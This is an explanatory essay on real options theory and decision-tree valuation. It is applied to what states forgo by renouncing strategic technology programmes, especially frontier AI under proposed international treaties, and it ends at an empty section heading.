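# Real options theory applied to renouncing strategic technology programmes

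## Options, irreversibility and what renunciation means

Real options theory is the part of financial economics that puts a value on being able to decide later. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to start, expand, delay or stop a real project. Economists developed the theory for firms choosing when to build a factory or open a mine, where the returns are uncertain and the money spent can't be recovered. States face similar choices about strategic technology, which is technology that national power depends on, such as nuclear weapons or the most capable AI models.

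A state that renounces a strategic technology programme commits, usually in a treaty, not to start or continue it. It loses both the benefits it expected and the option to decide later, when it knows more. Any estimate of what the state is giving up, whether made by its own government or by other states that intend to compensate it, should include the value of that option.

### From shares to state programmes

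A financial call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, on or before a set date. Suppose the fixed price is 100. If the share trades at 150 on that date, the holder buys it for 100 and gains 50, less what the option cost. If the share trades at 50, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only what it cost. Larger price swings raise the possible gain without raising the possible loss, so an option on a volatile share is worth more than an option on a stable one.

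*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) compares a firm that could build a factory to the holder of a financial call option. The firm can spend money now or later to get an asset of uncertain value. Firms get such opportunities from patents, land, or know-how built up over years. A state's opportunity to build a frontier AI programme (a national effort to train and run AI models as capable as the best in the world) comes from similar sources, such as engineers, electricity, access to chips, and the absence of a treaty forbidding it.

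Çetinkaya and Thiele (2014), in *Real Options*, match the terms of a share option with those of a firm's project. With one row added for income, the match carries over to a state like this:

| Term | Call option on a share | Firm's project | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying value | Price of the share | Present value of the cash the project will bring in | Worth of the completed programme to the state |
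| Exercise cost | Purchase price fixed in the option | Cost of building the project | Cost of building the programme |
| Expiry | Last date for buying | Moment the opportunity vanishes, for instance when a patent lapses | Moment a start stops being useful or possible, for instance after the engineers have left |
| Volatility | Yearly variation in the share price | Yearly variation in the project's value | Yearly variation in the programme's worth |
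| Income lost by waiting | Dividends that go to shareholders | Profits the project would have earned meanwhile | Security and economic benefits the programme would have brought meanwhile |

Volatility here means the standard deviation of the percentage change in value over a year. The right-hand column is the weaker one because a national AI programme, unlike a share, has no quoted price, and its expiry date depends partly on what rival states do.

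### A programme worth 150 or 50

The usual yardstick for a project is its net present value, or NPV: expected benefits minus expected costs, both discounted to today, for a plan fixed in advance. Take a programme that costs 100 to build and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal chance. The state will learn which before long. Leaving discounting aside, a commitment today has an NPV of

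½ × 150 + ½ × 50 − 100 = 0.

By that reckoning the programme is worth nothing, and a state that gives it up is owed nothing. But the state doesn't have to commit today. It can wait, build if the programme proves to be worth 150, and walk away if it proves to be worth 50. That plan is worth

½ × (150 − 100) + ½ × 0 = 25.

A state that accepts the NPV as compensation for giving up the programme for good is therefore underpaid by 25.

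The 25 gained by waiting depends on several assumptions. If the state would learn nothing by waiting, it would face the same even bet later, and waiting would be worth nothing. If the state could build at once and get its 100 back after bad news, building at once would also be worth 25. This is why irreversibility (when a step cannot be undone, or only at a large loss) matters so much to the theory. Waiting may also mean losing income. If a running programme would have brought in 30 during the wait, committing now is worth 30, which is more than 25, and the NPV is the right figure to use.

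The right to wait is also worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart. It is worth 40 if the programme could be worth 180 or 20, but only 5 if it could be worth 110 or 90, although the NPV is still 0 in both cases.

The two figures can differ even when the NPV is not zero. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell at $100 today; next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building at once has an NPV of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen has an NPV of $386. The firm should wait, even though the factory already looks profitable, and should not sell the opportunity for less than $386. Pindyck notes that if the firm could build only today or never, it should build today. It should also build today if the factory cost less than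 $642, because the revenue lost by waiting a year would then outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

### Where the idea came from

The idea has two origins, one in environmental economics and one in corporate finance. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land when development is irreversible and its benefits will become clearer with time. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the reasoning in a two-period model. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average will undervalue leaving the land alone. The error is the average payoff from choosing well in each case, minus the payoff from choosing once based on the averages. For the programme above, that is 25 minus 0. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option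 value for this gain from putting off an irreversible step until more is known.

Stewart Myers came to options by asking why firms don't borrow as much as the tax rules encourage them to. His answer, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976), began with the observation that part of a firm's market value comes from investments it has not made yet and may never make. He described such a growth opportunity as "a call option on a real asset". Heavy debt reduces the option's value, because shareholders will pass up some good investments if the proceeds would go to creditors. The value of an option therefore depends on whether its owner will use it sensibly, and this applies to governments at least as much as to firms.

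McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, opened with a government's plan to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would do lasting damage, but a government that waits can still build later. They derived a formula for the value of an opportunity to invest that never expires, when the project's value changes at random. With an interest rate of 2 per cent, a volatility of about 14 per cent and no expected growth, the opportunity to invest in a project with an NPV of zero is worth 25 cents for every dollar of building cost, and the owner does best to wait until benefits reach twice the cost. If the project's value shrinks by 5 per cent a year on average, the opportunity is worth 6.3 cents per dollar. McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value suddenly fall to zero, as when a competitor brings out something better. For investors indifferent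 to risk, a higher chance of collapse makes the opportunity worth less and makes it best to invest sooner. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), kept the main result that waiting until benefits are twice the cost can be right on reasonable assumptions.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gathered this work into a book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, in 1994. Fisher showed that their option value is formally the same quantity as the environmental economists'. Çetinkaya and Thiele report that the book offers two ways of calculating it. An analyst can price the option from traded assets that carry the same risk as the project. If there are none, the analyst works backwards through the possible decisions, using a discount rate that can't be taken from the market. The choice of method may be a technicality for a firm with an oilfield, but a state with a weapons or AI programme may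 find no traded assets that carry the same risk, and so no market price for its option.

### Permanent, paused and conditional

How much a state gives up depends on the kind of promise it makes. A state that permanently renounces the 150-or-50 programme gives up the full 25.

A pause is a renunciation with an end date. If it ends after the state has learnt what the programme is worth, and waiting carries no penalty, the state loses nothing by pausing, because it would have waited anyway. In practice, delay does carry penalties, because the state loses income and staff and falls behind rivals outside the agreement.

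A conditional promise holds until something happens, for instance until scientists agree on how to build the technology safely. What the state gives up by making one depends on how the condition is correlated with the programme's value. If the ban lifts whenever the programme is worth 150, and only then, the state keeps the whole 25. If it lifts half the time, regardless of the programme's value, the state keeps 12.5. If it lifts only when the programme is worth 50, the state keeps nothing, even though the promise looks just as temporary. For AI, a safety condition is probably closer to the favourable case, because a system is worth more to its owner if the owner can control it. But that correlation is a guess, and a long wait would reduce the gain.

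Many treaties blur these distinctions because they let a party leave after giving notice. A state that could leave and resume the programme still holds some fraction of the programme's value, called its retained share. Delay can also mean either waiting to build, which is postponing the programme while keeping the right to start it, as Sweden did for years with nuclear weapons, or waiting to join, which is postponing accession to a treaty that forbids the programme.

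### What current AI proposals ask states to give up

Most current proposals for AI are conditional promises or pauses. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned that kind of demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction.

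Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and restricts research into better training methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation. The halt would last, potentially for decades, until conditions such as a proven record in making AI systems safe were met. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful capabilities and give up the American lead. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) the treaty bodies could use those months to make sure that it leaves without the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Members would therefore keep the option to resume development once the conditions are met, but would have almost no way to exercise it early by withdrawing.

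Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes something much closer to a pause. A cap on computing power would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

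Most states have no frontier programme to stop, so they would be renouncing an option they have not used. Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions in reserve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also discusses sharing AI resources to attract states that are not at the forefront. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the access to nuclear power that states without nuclear weapons received under the treaty as a sort of compensation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a different offer, in which national developers could join a frontier project of the United States and its allies instead of training their own frontier models.

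The inducement for China might be a threat. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Such a threat would make refusal worse for China without compensating it for giving up the option.

None of these offers comes with an estimate of what the lost option is worth, and nobody seems to have published one. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no option valuation of a state's renunciation of frontier AI, though journals, books or ministries' files may contain one. Option valuations do exist for firms. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models when a company should adopt AI, and *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) values a company's AI projects as a set of options. Related work on states takes other approaches.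 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine whether a moratorium on superintelligence runs against a state's self-interest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates what a month's pause is worth in risk avoided. Under its benchmark assumptions, that value falls the later the pause begins and turns negative after about sixteen months. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends tracking chips and monitoring their use now, which would in effect give governments an option to restrain AI later if they judge it necessary.

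A short passage in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes closest to applying option reasoning to the treaty decision itself. It notes that a state that signs could withdraw and restart its programme, and that a state that does not sign could do so later. Both are possible in principle, but an option valuation would have to estimate how much of the programme would remain at withdrawal, or how much of the chance to stop it would remain at a later signing.

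Analysts disagree about whether anyone could produce such a figure. The most ambitious view is that the right to build can be priced like a financial option, from traded assets whose value moves with the programme's, so the price doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or attitude to risk. Others hold that no such assets exist for a national programme, and that a state can value the right only with a decision tree, which maps its possible choices and their outcomes using the state's own estimates. Sceptics deny that the right is an option in any useful sense, because a real option requires a credible right, a limited downside and a genuine decision still to come. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* takes these conditions from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal.

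## The case for pricing a renounced programme like a financial option

Governments that want another state to renounce a programme are in effect offering to buy its option to build. The state shouldn't accept less than that option is worth. The option is worth at least the programme's NPV, because the state could build today, and at least zero, because it could choose never to build. It is worth more than both whenever the chance to make a better decision later is worth more than the income lost by waiting.

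The closest parallel is a conservation easement, in which a landowner takes money in return for a promise not to develop the land. Tegene, Wiebe and Kuhn (1999), in *Irreversible Investment Under Uncertainty*, treat building on farmland as an irreversible investment and include the value of the option to develop in the compensation. *The Effects of Potential Land Development on Agricultural Land Prices*, which covers about three thousand US counties, found evidence that farmland prices also include the value of being able to develop later.

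Governments also sell such rights. *The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2012) recommends that the government calculate option values when it schedules offshore oil leases and sets minimum bids. Robert Merton, a founder of option pricing, made the general point in his Nobel lecture. His examples included drilling rights, deposit insurance and student loan guarantees, according to the online economics library Econlib.

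These arguments support counting the option's value. A more ambitious claim is that market prices can supply that value. This would be especially useful in a treaty negotiation, where the state giving up its programme has reason to exaggerate the programme's prospects and the states paying have reason to understate them. If the price followed from market data, they wouldn't have to argue about those prospects.

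### Copying the payoff

*Option Pricing* (Cox, Ross and Rubinstein, 1979) shows how this works with a share that costs $50 today and will be worth either $100 or $25 at the end of the period. Anyone can borrow or lend at 25 per cent interest. An option to buy the share for $50 then will pay $50 if the share rises and nothing if it falls.

An investor can get the same payoff without the option by buying two-thirds of a share for $33.33 and borrowing $13.33 of that. If the share rises, the holding is worth $66.67 and the debt has grown to $16.67, which leaves $50. If the share falls, the holding is worth $16.67, just enough to repay the debt. The investor has put in $20, so the option must also cost $20. If it sold for $25, a trader could sell three options, buy two shares, borrow $40 and keep the remaining $15, with no further gain or loss whatever the share did. If it sold for $15, the reverse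 trade would make a profit.

The 150-or-50 programme can be priced the same way if investors can trade an asset whose future value will match the programme's in both cases. If the asset sells for 100 today and interest is again ignored, an investor can buy half a unit with 25 of their own money and 25 borrowed. After repaying the loan, the investor has 50 in the good case and nothing in the bad one.

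The earlier calculation also gave 25, but it required the two outcomes to be equally likely, and this one doesn't. A minister who thought the good outcome had a 70 per cent chance would value the option at 35, yet could buy the same payoff on the market for 25. A minister who thought it had a 30 per cent chance would value the option at 15, but would be foolish to sell it for that when the market pays 25 for the same payoff. Investors' beliefs still affect the option's value through the price of the asset. If they became more pessimistic and the asset fell to 80, half a unit would cost 40 and the option would be worth 15.

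In general, let the asset's price be multiplied by u if it rises and by d if it falls, and let R be one plus the interest rate. An option that will be worth C<sub>u</sub> after a rise and C<sub>d</sub> after a fall is worth today

C = [p × C<sub>u</sub> + (1 − p) × C<sub>d</sub>] / R, where p = (R − d) / (u − d).

The number p can be treated as the probability of a rise at which investors indifferent to risk would accept the asset's current price, so economists call this risk-neutral pricing. The calculation does not use the actual probability of a rise. For the $50 share, u is 2, d is ½ and R is 1.25, so p is ½ and the option is worth ½ × 50 / 1.25 = $20.

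With several periods, the analyst starts from the last one and works backwards. An investor copying the option must change the mix of shares and debt after every move in the share price, but never has to add money. As the periods become shorter and more numerous, the result approaches the value given by the formula for share options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973.

Pindyck applies the method to the widget factory, which was worth $300 if built at once and $386 as an option. An investor who owns the option can also sell 8.5 widgets short, by borrowing and selling them now and buying them back next year. If the widget price rises to $150, the option is worth $850 and the widgets cost $1,275 to buy back. If it falls to $50, the option is worth nothing and the widgets cost $425. The investor owes a net $425 either way, so the position carries no risk.

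The price of widgets isn't expected to rise on average, so nobody would lend them out without a fee of 10 per cent a year, the going rate of return. Once Pindyck includes that fee, the option is again worth $386. In the general model, this fee is the payout rate.

### When to build

A real programme's value keeps changing, and McDonald and Siegel's model lets it change continuously. Pindyck's derivation of their result starts from an assumption about V, the underlying value of the programme:

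dV = αV dt + σV dz.

V follows geometric Brownian motion. Over a short time dt, it grows by an expected proportion α dt and is hit by a random shock. The volatility σ scales the shock, and dz is a random draw with mean zero and variance dt. Because shocks are proportional to V, the same draw moves the value of a programme worth 200 by twice as much as that of one worth 100, and V never becomes negative. The state knows V today, but its forecasts become less certain further into the future.

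Investors who bear the risk in V require a yearly return, μ. Growth in V provides α of it, and the rest, δ = μ − α, must come as income. This payout rate, δ, is the income lost each year by waiting, as a proportion of V. If δ were zero, the state would lose no income by waiting and would never build. If δ were very large, the state would have to choose between building now and never building, so NPV would be the right guide.

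Now let I be the cost of building and F(V) the value of the option. An investor holds the option and sells short F′(V) units of an asset that tracks V, where F′ is the amount by which F changes when V changes by one. A shock to V then moves the two holdings by equal and opposite amounts. Two things are left, both of them certain. One is a gain of ½σ²V²F″ a year, which comes from the upward curve of F (F″ measures how sharply it bends). The other is the fee of δVF′ on the short position. A riskless holding must earn the riskless interest rate r on its value, F − VF′, or traders could make money for nothing. So

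½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

Neither the expected growth rate nor anyone's attitude to risk appears in this equation, except in so far as they affect δ. Since the option must be worthless if V is zero, the solution is

F(V) = AV<sup>β</sup>, with β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

With a positive payout rate, β is always greater than 1. Two unknowns remain: the constant A, and V\*, the value at which the state should build. At V\* the option must be worth what the state gets by using it, so AV\*<sup>β</sup> = V\* − I. The two sides must also have the same slope there, so βAV\*<sup>β−1</sup> = 1. If they met at an angle, the state could gain by building a little earlier or later. Multiplying the slope condition by V\*/β turns it into AV\*<sup>β</sup> = V\*/β. The two conditions together give V\*/β = V\* − I, and hence

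V\* = β/(β − 1) × I and A = (V\* − I)/V\*<sup>β</sup>.

McDonald and Siegel show that a payment of 1, due on the day V first reaches a level C, is worth (V/C)<sup>β</sup> today. This factor accounts for the delay and for the chance that V never reaches C. A state that resolves to build when V reaches C therefore holds a right worth (C − I) × (V/C)<sup>β</sup>, and V\* is the C that maximises this value.

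### A programme with zero NPV

In Pindyck's base case, r and δ are both 4 per cent, so the terms in r − δ vanish. With a volatility of 20 per cent, McDonald and Siegel's figure for the stock market, 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2 and β is ½ + √2.25 = 2. On these figures, the state should build when the programme is worth twice what it costs.

Suppose the programme costs 100 and is worth 100 today. If the state plans to build when the value reaches 200, it would gain 100 at that point, and the factor is (100/200)² = ¼, so the option is worth 25. (The match with the 150-or-50 example is a coincidence.) The option would be worth about 22 if the state planned to build at either 150 or 300.

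At a volatility of 40 per cent, 2r/σ² falls to ½ and β to about 1.37. The threshold rises to about 373 and the option is worth about 45. The table shows results for other starting values, still with a cost of 100.

| Programme's value today | NPV | Option at 20% volatility | Option at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | 6 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| 150 | 50 | 56 | 79 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 (build now) | 117 |
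| 300 | 200 | 200 (build now) | 203 |

The top row matters most for renunciation. A government that shelved a programme after finding it would return half its cost would still give something up by promising never to build it. Near the bottom of the table, the option is worth little or nothing more than the NPV, because the state should already be building or is close to the point where it should.

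The results are sensitive to the cost of waiting. If δ is 8 per cent and volatility 20 per cent, the threshold drops to 139 and the value of the option on the zero-NPV programme to 12.

### Why uncertainty raises the price

Doubling the volatility raised the least acceptable payment for the zero-NPV programme from 25 to 45, although the programme is worth no more today, and it also raised the threshold for building. Uncertainty can therefore lead a state to demand a high price for renouncing a programme that it is in no hurry to start. This is rational under the theory, though the governments negotiating with that state may think it is bluffing. Pindyck sees the same combination in the oil industry of the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, and companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. The episode fits the theory,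 though it can't show that uncertainty alone drove up lease prices.

Uncertainty about costs also raises the option's value. McDonald and Siegel let the cost of building vary at random as well, and in their model the state should build when the ratio of value to cost is high enough. If value and cost each have a volatility of 20 per cent, move independently and have no expected growth, the option on the zero-NPV programme is worth 34, compared with 25 when the cost is fixed. If value and cost tend to rise and fall together, the option is worth less than 34 because the ratio between them is steadier.

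This affects the form of compensation in a treaty. *Permanent and Temporary Policy Incentives for Conservation under Stochastic Returns* (Shah and Ando, 2016) models a landowner who can keep a forest and earn carbon credits or clear it for palm oil, with both incomes uncertain. In a University of Illinois release about the study, *Conservation decisions rely on balancing incentives with unpredictable variables* (2016), Ando explains that landowners will accept less if the income from conserving rises and falls with the income from developing. By analogy, a state might accept less to give up its own AI programme if it were paid with a share in another country's AI revenues rather than a fixed sum, because the share would be worth most when the state would most regret its promise.

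McDonald and Siegel point out an exception to the rule that volatility raises the price. If the programme does well when the economy does well, investors will want a higher return as its volatility rises. With expected growth unchanged, that raises the payout rate δ and lowers the option's value. Suppose that doubling the volatility to 40 per cent also raised the required return by six percentage points. The payout rate would then be 10 per cent, β would be 2 again, and the option would again be worth 25. For a weapons programme the effect could go the other way, because a deterrent may be worth most when everything else is going badly.

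### Why a longer promise costs more

McDonald and Siegel's formula assumes the right to build never expires, and they note that an expiring patent is worth less than a perpetual one. For the zero-NPV programme at 20 per cent volatility, the right is worth about 8 if it lasts one year, between 15 and 16 if it lasts five, and 25 if it never expires. If a state's engineers will have dispersed in five years, the right it can sell is worth correspondingly less.

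The length of the promise makes a much bigger difference. If the state promises not to build for five years, it gives up only about 0.3, because the programme would probably not have reached the threshold of 200 in that time anyway. At 40 per cent volatility it gives up about 0.7, compared with 45 for a permanent promise. A pause costs more if the state is ready to build. When the programme is already worth 200, at 20 per cent volatility, a five-year delay costs about 12 and permanent renunciation costs 100.

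Shah and Ando found a similar gap for land. A permanent promise generally costs much more to buy than a temporary one, particularly when incomes are very uncertain and the discount rate is low. The two cost nearly the same when the discount rate is high and there is little uncertainty. Shah and Ando calculated what a profit-seeking landowner ought to accept, using Indonesian data as an illustration, rather than recording what landowners did accept.

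On this reasoning, the five-year cap that Finke proposes should cost most signatories far less than the halt in the MIRI draft, which could last decades. But the calculation leaves out any ground a state would lose to non-signatories during the pause.

### What the formula assumes

According to Çetinkaya and Thiele, the key assumptions of option pricing are that investors can trade the asset continuously, that there are no opportunities for riskless profit, and that the asset's price follows geometric Brownian motion. The last assumption excludes sudden jumps, such as when a foreign breakthrough makes the programme worthless overnight. The derivation also holds σ, δ and r constant forever. It assumes that the state can build at once, for a known sum that it can't recover, and that it will choose the right moment. It also assumes that nobody else can use the right to build or take it away,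 and that rivals matter only through δ, which Pindyck suggests can stand for competitors' expansion.

McDonald and Siegel were willing to apply the rule to governments. V is then the analysts' best estimate of the gain in social welfare, even though the government couldn't sell that gain.

The most important assumption is that some traded asset, or mix of assets, moves exactly with V. Pindyck expects to find one for most commodities and many manufactured goods, but perhaps not for a new product unrelated to anything on the market. If no such asset exists for a state's programme either, an analyst can still solve almost the same equation with a chosen discount rate in place of r, but the result will again depend on the judgement of whoever chose the rate.

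## The case for a decision tree built on the state's own estimates

If no traded asset moves in value with a national AI programme, market prices cannot show what the programme would be worth, so somebody has to judge that and how likely it is to succeed. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, prefer to set out those judgements stage by stage rather than combine them in the volatility figure of a pricing formula.

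Their tool is the decision tree, which is older than real options theory. Smith (1999), in *Much Ado About Options*, notes that analysts have modelled later decisions this way since the 1960s. In one classic problem, an oil prospector can gather information about a field before deciding whether to drill, which is effectively an option. Smith also notes that value means different things in the two traditions. An option price is what the right would sell for on a market, whereas a tree gives what the right is worth to its owner, given the owner's beliefs and preferences. For a state, the tree's value is the smallest payment that would leave it no worse off for renouncing.

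Gertner and Rosenfield (1999), in *How real options lead to better decisions*, prefer decision trees when investors trade no comparable security, because the person responsible for the decision can follow them. A minister can question an estimate that a large training run has a 40 per cent chance of working, whereas few could question an estimate that volatility is 40 per cent.

The formula can also lead to the wrong strategy. *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making* examines how the drug company Merck used an option model to justify a research investment, and concludes that the assumptions in standard models can conflict with the results of strategic analysis. Users may need to build a new model for each case, as they do when they draw a decision tree.

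Analysts were applying these methods to state technology programmes by the 1970s. *A decision analysis of the U.S. breeder reactor program* (Manne and Richels, 1978) used a tree to compare strategies ranging from accelerating work on breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, to abandoning it. *Analyzing the Reprocessing Decision* (Heising, 1978) studied the American decision to defer indefinitely the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, which recovers plutonium. That decision was close to a renunciation, and Heising's costs included its effect on when breeder reactors could enter service. A state that gives up one stage of a technology may also lose the later stages that depend on it.

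### A frontier AI programme in three stages

Borison (2003) lists the steps in *Real Options Analysis*. The analyst draws the choices and uncertain events, assigns probabilities based on judgement, calculates the net value at the end of every path, and then works back to the beginning, a step called backward induction.

The example below concerns a state considering a programme. It uses invented figures and leaves out discounting for now. How well a ministry could estimate real figures is a separate question.

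| Stage | Cost | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | Succeeds with chance 0.5; otherwise the programme is over |
| Large computing cluster and team | 10 | Succeeds with chance 0.4; otherwise the programme is over |
| Final stage | 40 | Yields 200 (chance 0.4) or 20 (chance 0.6); the state learns which before it pays |

Suppose first that the government commits the whole budget of 52 and spends it whatever happens. It gets something back only if the first two stages both succeed, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The average yield is then 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92. The NPV is

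0.2 × 92 − 52 = −33.6.

A government that is free to stop has to begin its reasoning at the other end, because it can't tell whether the research is worth 2 until it knows what success would lead to. If the final stage will yield 200, the state pays 40 and gains 160. If it will yield 20, the state stops, since going on would lose another 20. Just before it learns which, its position is worth

0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 0 = 64.

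One stage earlier, the cluster costs 10 and gives a 0.4 chance of reaching that position:

0.4 × 64 − 10 = 15.6.

At the start, the research costs 2 and gives an even chance of reaching the cluster decision:

0.5 × 15.6 − 2 = 5.8.

If any of these results had been negative, the state would have stopped at that point and the value there would have been zero. None was negative, so the state should start the programme and ask for at least 5.8 to give it up.

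Almost all of the gap between −33.6 and 5.8 comes from the government's willingness to close the programme after a technical failure. If it did this but always went ahead with the final stage when the technology worked, the programme would be worth 3.4. Being able to cancel a final stage that will yield only 20 adds the other 2.4.

The 5.8 is also an average of very unequal outcomes. The state has a 50 per cent chance of losing 2, a 42 per cent chance of losing 12 and an 8 per cent chance of gaining 148. A state that turned down 5.8 and built would probably regret it, even though 5.8 was a fair price.

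### How the price changes as the programme advances

| When the state renounces | Chance of getting this far | Lowest acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1 | 5.8 |
| After the research succeeds | 0.5 | 15.6 |
| After the cluster succeeds | 0.2 | 64 |
| After learning that the yield will be 200 | 0.08 | 160 |

Money already spent doesn't affect these figures. The price rises because the state has less left to pay and has passed points where it might have failed. The price is zero after a failure.

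On these figures, other governments would pay less on average by making a deal at the start than by waiting and paying only the states that succeed. A deal at the start costs 5.8. If they wait until the cluster has worked, they have a one-in-five chance of having to pay 64, which is 12.8 on average. The difference of 7 is what the state can expect to spend on the research and the cluster in the meantime, and the later price has to cover what that spending achieved. A state also gains nothing by starting a programme just to raise its price. It would pay 2 for an even chance of selling for 15.6, which is worth a net 5.8 on average, the same as selling at once.

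A change in one estimate can remove the price altogether. If the cluster's chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the position after successful research is worth 0.2 × 64 − 10 = 2.8. The programme as a whole is then worth

0.5 × 2.8 − 2 = −0.6,

so the state shouldn't start it and gives up nothing by promising not to. The dividing line is a chance of about 0.22. A state that has already done the research successfully is in a different position, because it should still go on and should still want 2.8.

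The zero depends on which events the analyst put into the tree. This tree lets the state start at only one moment, with a fixed chance of success. Suppose there is an even chance that progress elsewhere will bring the cluster's prospects back up to 0.4 in a few years. The right to start then is worth half of 5.8, or 2.9, even though nobody should start today. McDonald and Siegel's formula includes this kind of value automatically because it lets the programme's value keep changing indefinitely, but in a decision tree the analyst has to add a branch for it.

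### What the state would have anyway

The tree above treats renunciation as worth exactly nothing, but a state without its own programme may still benefit from other countries' AI. The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation*, written for panels assessing research at the US Department of Energy, deals with this by starting the tree with the government's choice, so that one branch has the programme and the other doesn't. In its example, American industry would have a 30 per cent chance of a moderate advance in lighting without federal research. With federal research, the chance is 50 per cent, and there is a further 10 per cent chance of a larger advance. The expected benefits are $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it. The programme gets credit only for the difference, $813 million. (These figures are illustrative too.)

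The same subtraction can greatly reduce what the state loses by renouncing AI. Suppose that whenever the technology would yield 200 at home, the state could get 60 of it by buying access to foreign models, so its own programme adds 140. Working back through the tree gives the programme a value of 40 before the state learns the yield, 6 before the cluster and only 1 at the start. The subtraction covers only access the state would have had without a treaty, because access that the other parties offer in return for its signature is part of their payment.

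The department's panels found this subtraction hard. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) reports on six of them. Where private research was already large, the effect of the federal programme was a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, and the panels had little confidence in their estimates of it. Most states considering an AI programme would face the same problem, since companies and governments elsewhere are doing most of the work.

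### Pilots as paid learning

A cheap first stage can be worth paying for even if it produces nothing useful itself. Gertner and Rosenfield give the example of a chemical plant that will cost $50 million, including $500,000 for planning and environmental permits. A company that spends the $500,000 first finds out whether it can get approval before risking the other $49.5 million.

Gaurav Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, published in September 2026, works out when such a step pays off for AI. Its model concerns firms adopting AI, not states developing it, and Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm that may hold investments affected by the paper's subject. In the model, a firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying earns income at once but commits the firm to a system that benefits only partly from later progress. A pilot earns no income but builds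 skills that make later deployment more profitable. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing from it. A firm that piloted or waited then sees how far AI has advanced and deploys only if doing so is profitable.

A pilot beats waiting when

p < δ × E[Δ].

Here p is the pilot's cost, Δ is the amount by which the firm's new skills raise the value of its later decision, E is the average over all the ways AI might develop, and δ discounts the result to today. In Tewari's illustration, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. If the firm expects AI to become 80 per cent better, the skills are worth about 0.22, so the pilot is worth its cost. If it expects only a 40 per cent improvement, they are worth less than 0.02, so waiting is better. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot. On this test, a demonstration that leaves the firm no better prepared for deployment has almost no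 value, and the same would be true of a ministry's showpiece chatbot.

Tewari's pilot adds a known amount of skill but gives no information about whether the project will work. The paper acknowledges that a real pilot could do both, and for the state's programme the information may be more valuable than the skill. Suppose the research has succeeded, and a small training run could show for certain whether the large cluster would work. The state would then pay for the cluster only in the 40 per cent of cases where it would work. Its position would be worth 0.4 × (64 − 10) = 21.6 instead of 15.6, so it should pay up to 6 for the test.

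A less reliable test is worth much less. If the small run gives the right answer four times in five, whether that answer is yes or no, the state should pay no more than about 0.5 for it. Such a test would stop the state from building many clusters that would fail, but also some that would work.

Pilots can also make a programme worth starting when it otherwise wouldn't be. With the cluster's chance of success at 0.2, the programme wasn't worth starting, but if a fully reliable test is available for 2, the programme is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 54 − 2) − 2 = 2.4. A treaty that restricts research as well as large training runs, as the MIRI draft does, can therefore impose a loss on a state even when a tree without pilots shows none.

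The main thing missing from this account is rivals. Tewari allows for competition only by subtracting a fixed cost from the value of waiting and of piloting. Gertner and Rosenfield discuss the trade-off more fully using the example of Sony, which had opened an entertainment centre in San Francisco and could have built several at once. Sony would have learned more about demand from several centres and might have kept competitors out, but it would have lost more money if the idea failed. A state that fears a rival's lead has a similar reason to spend more on a programme's early stages than an investor without rivals would.

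### Which discount rate to use

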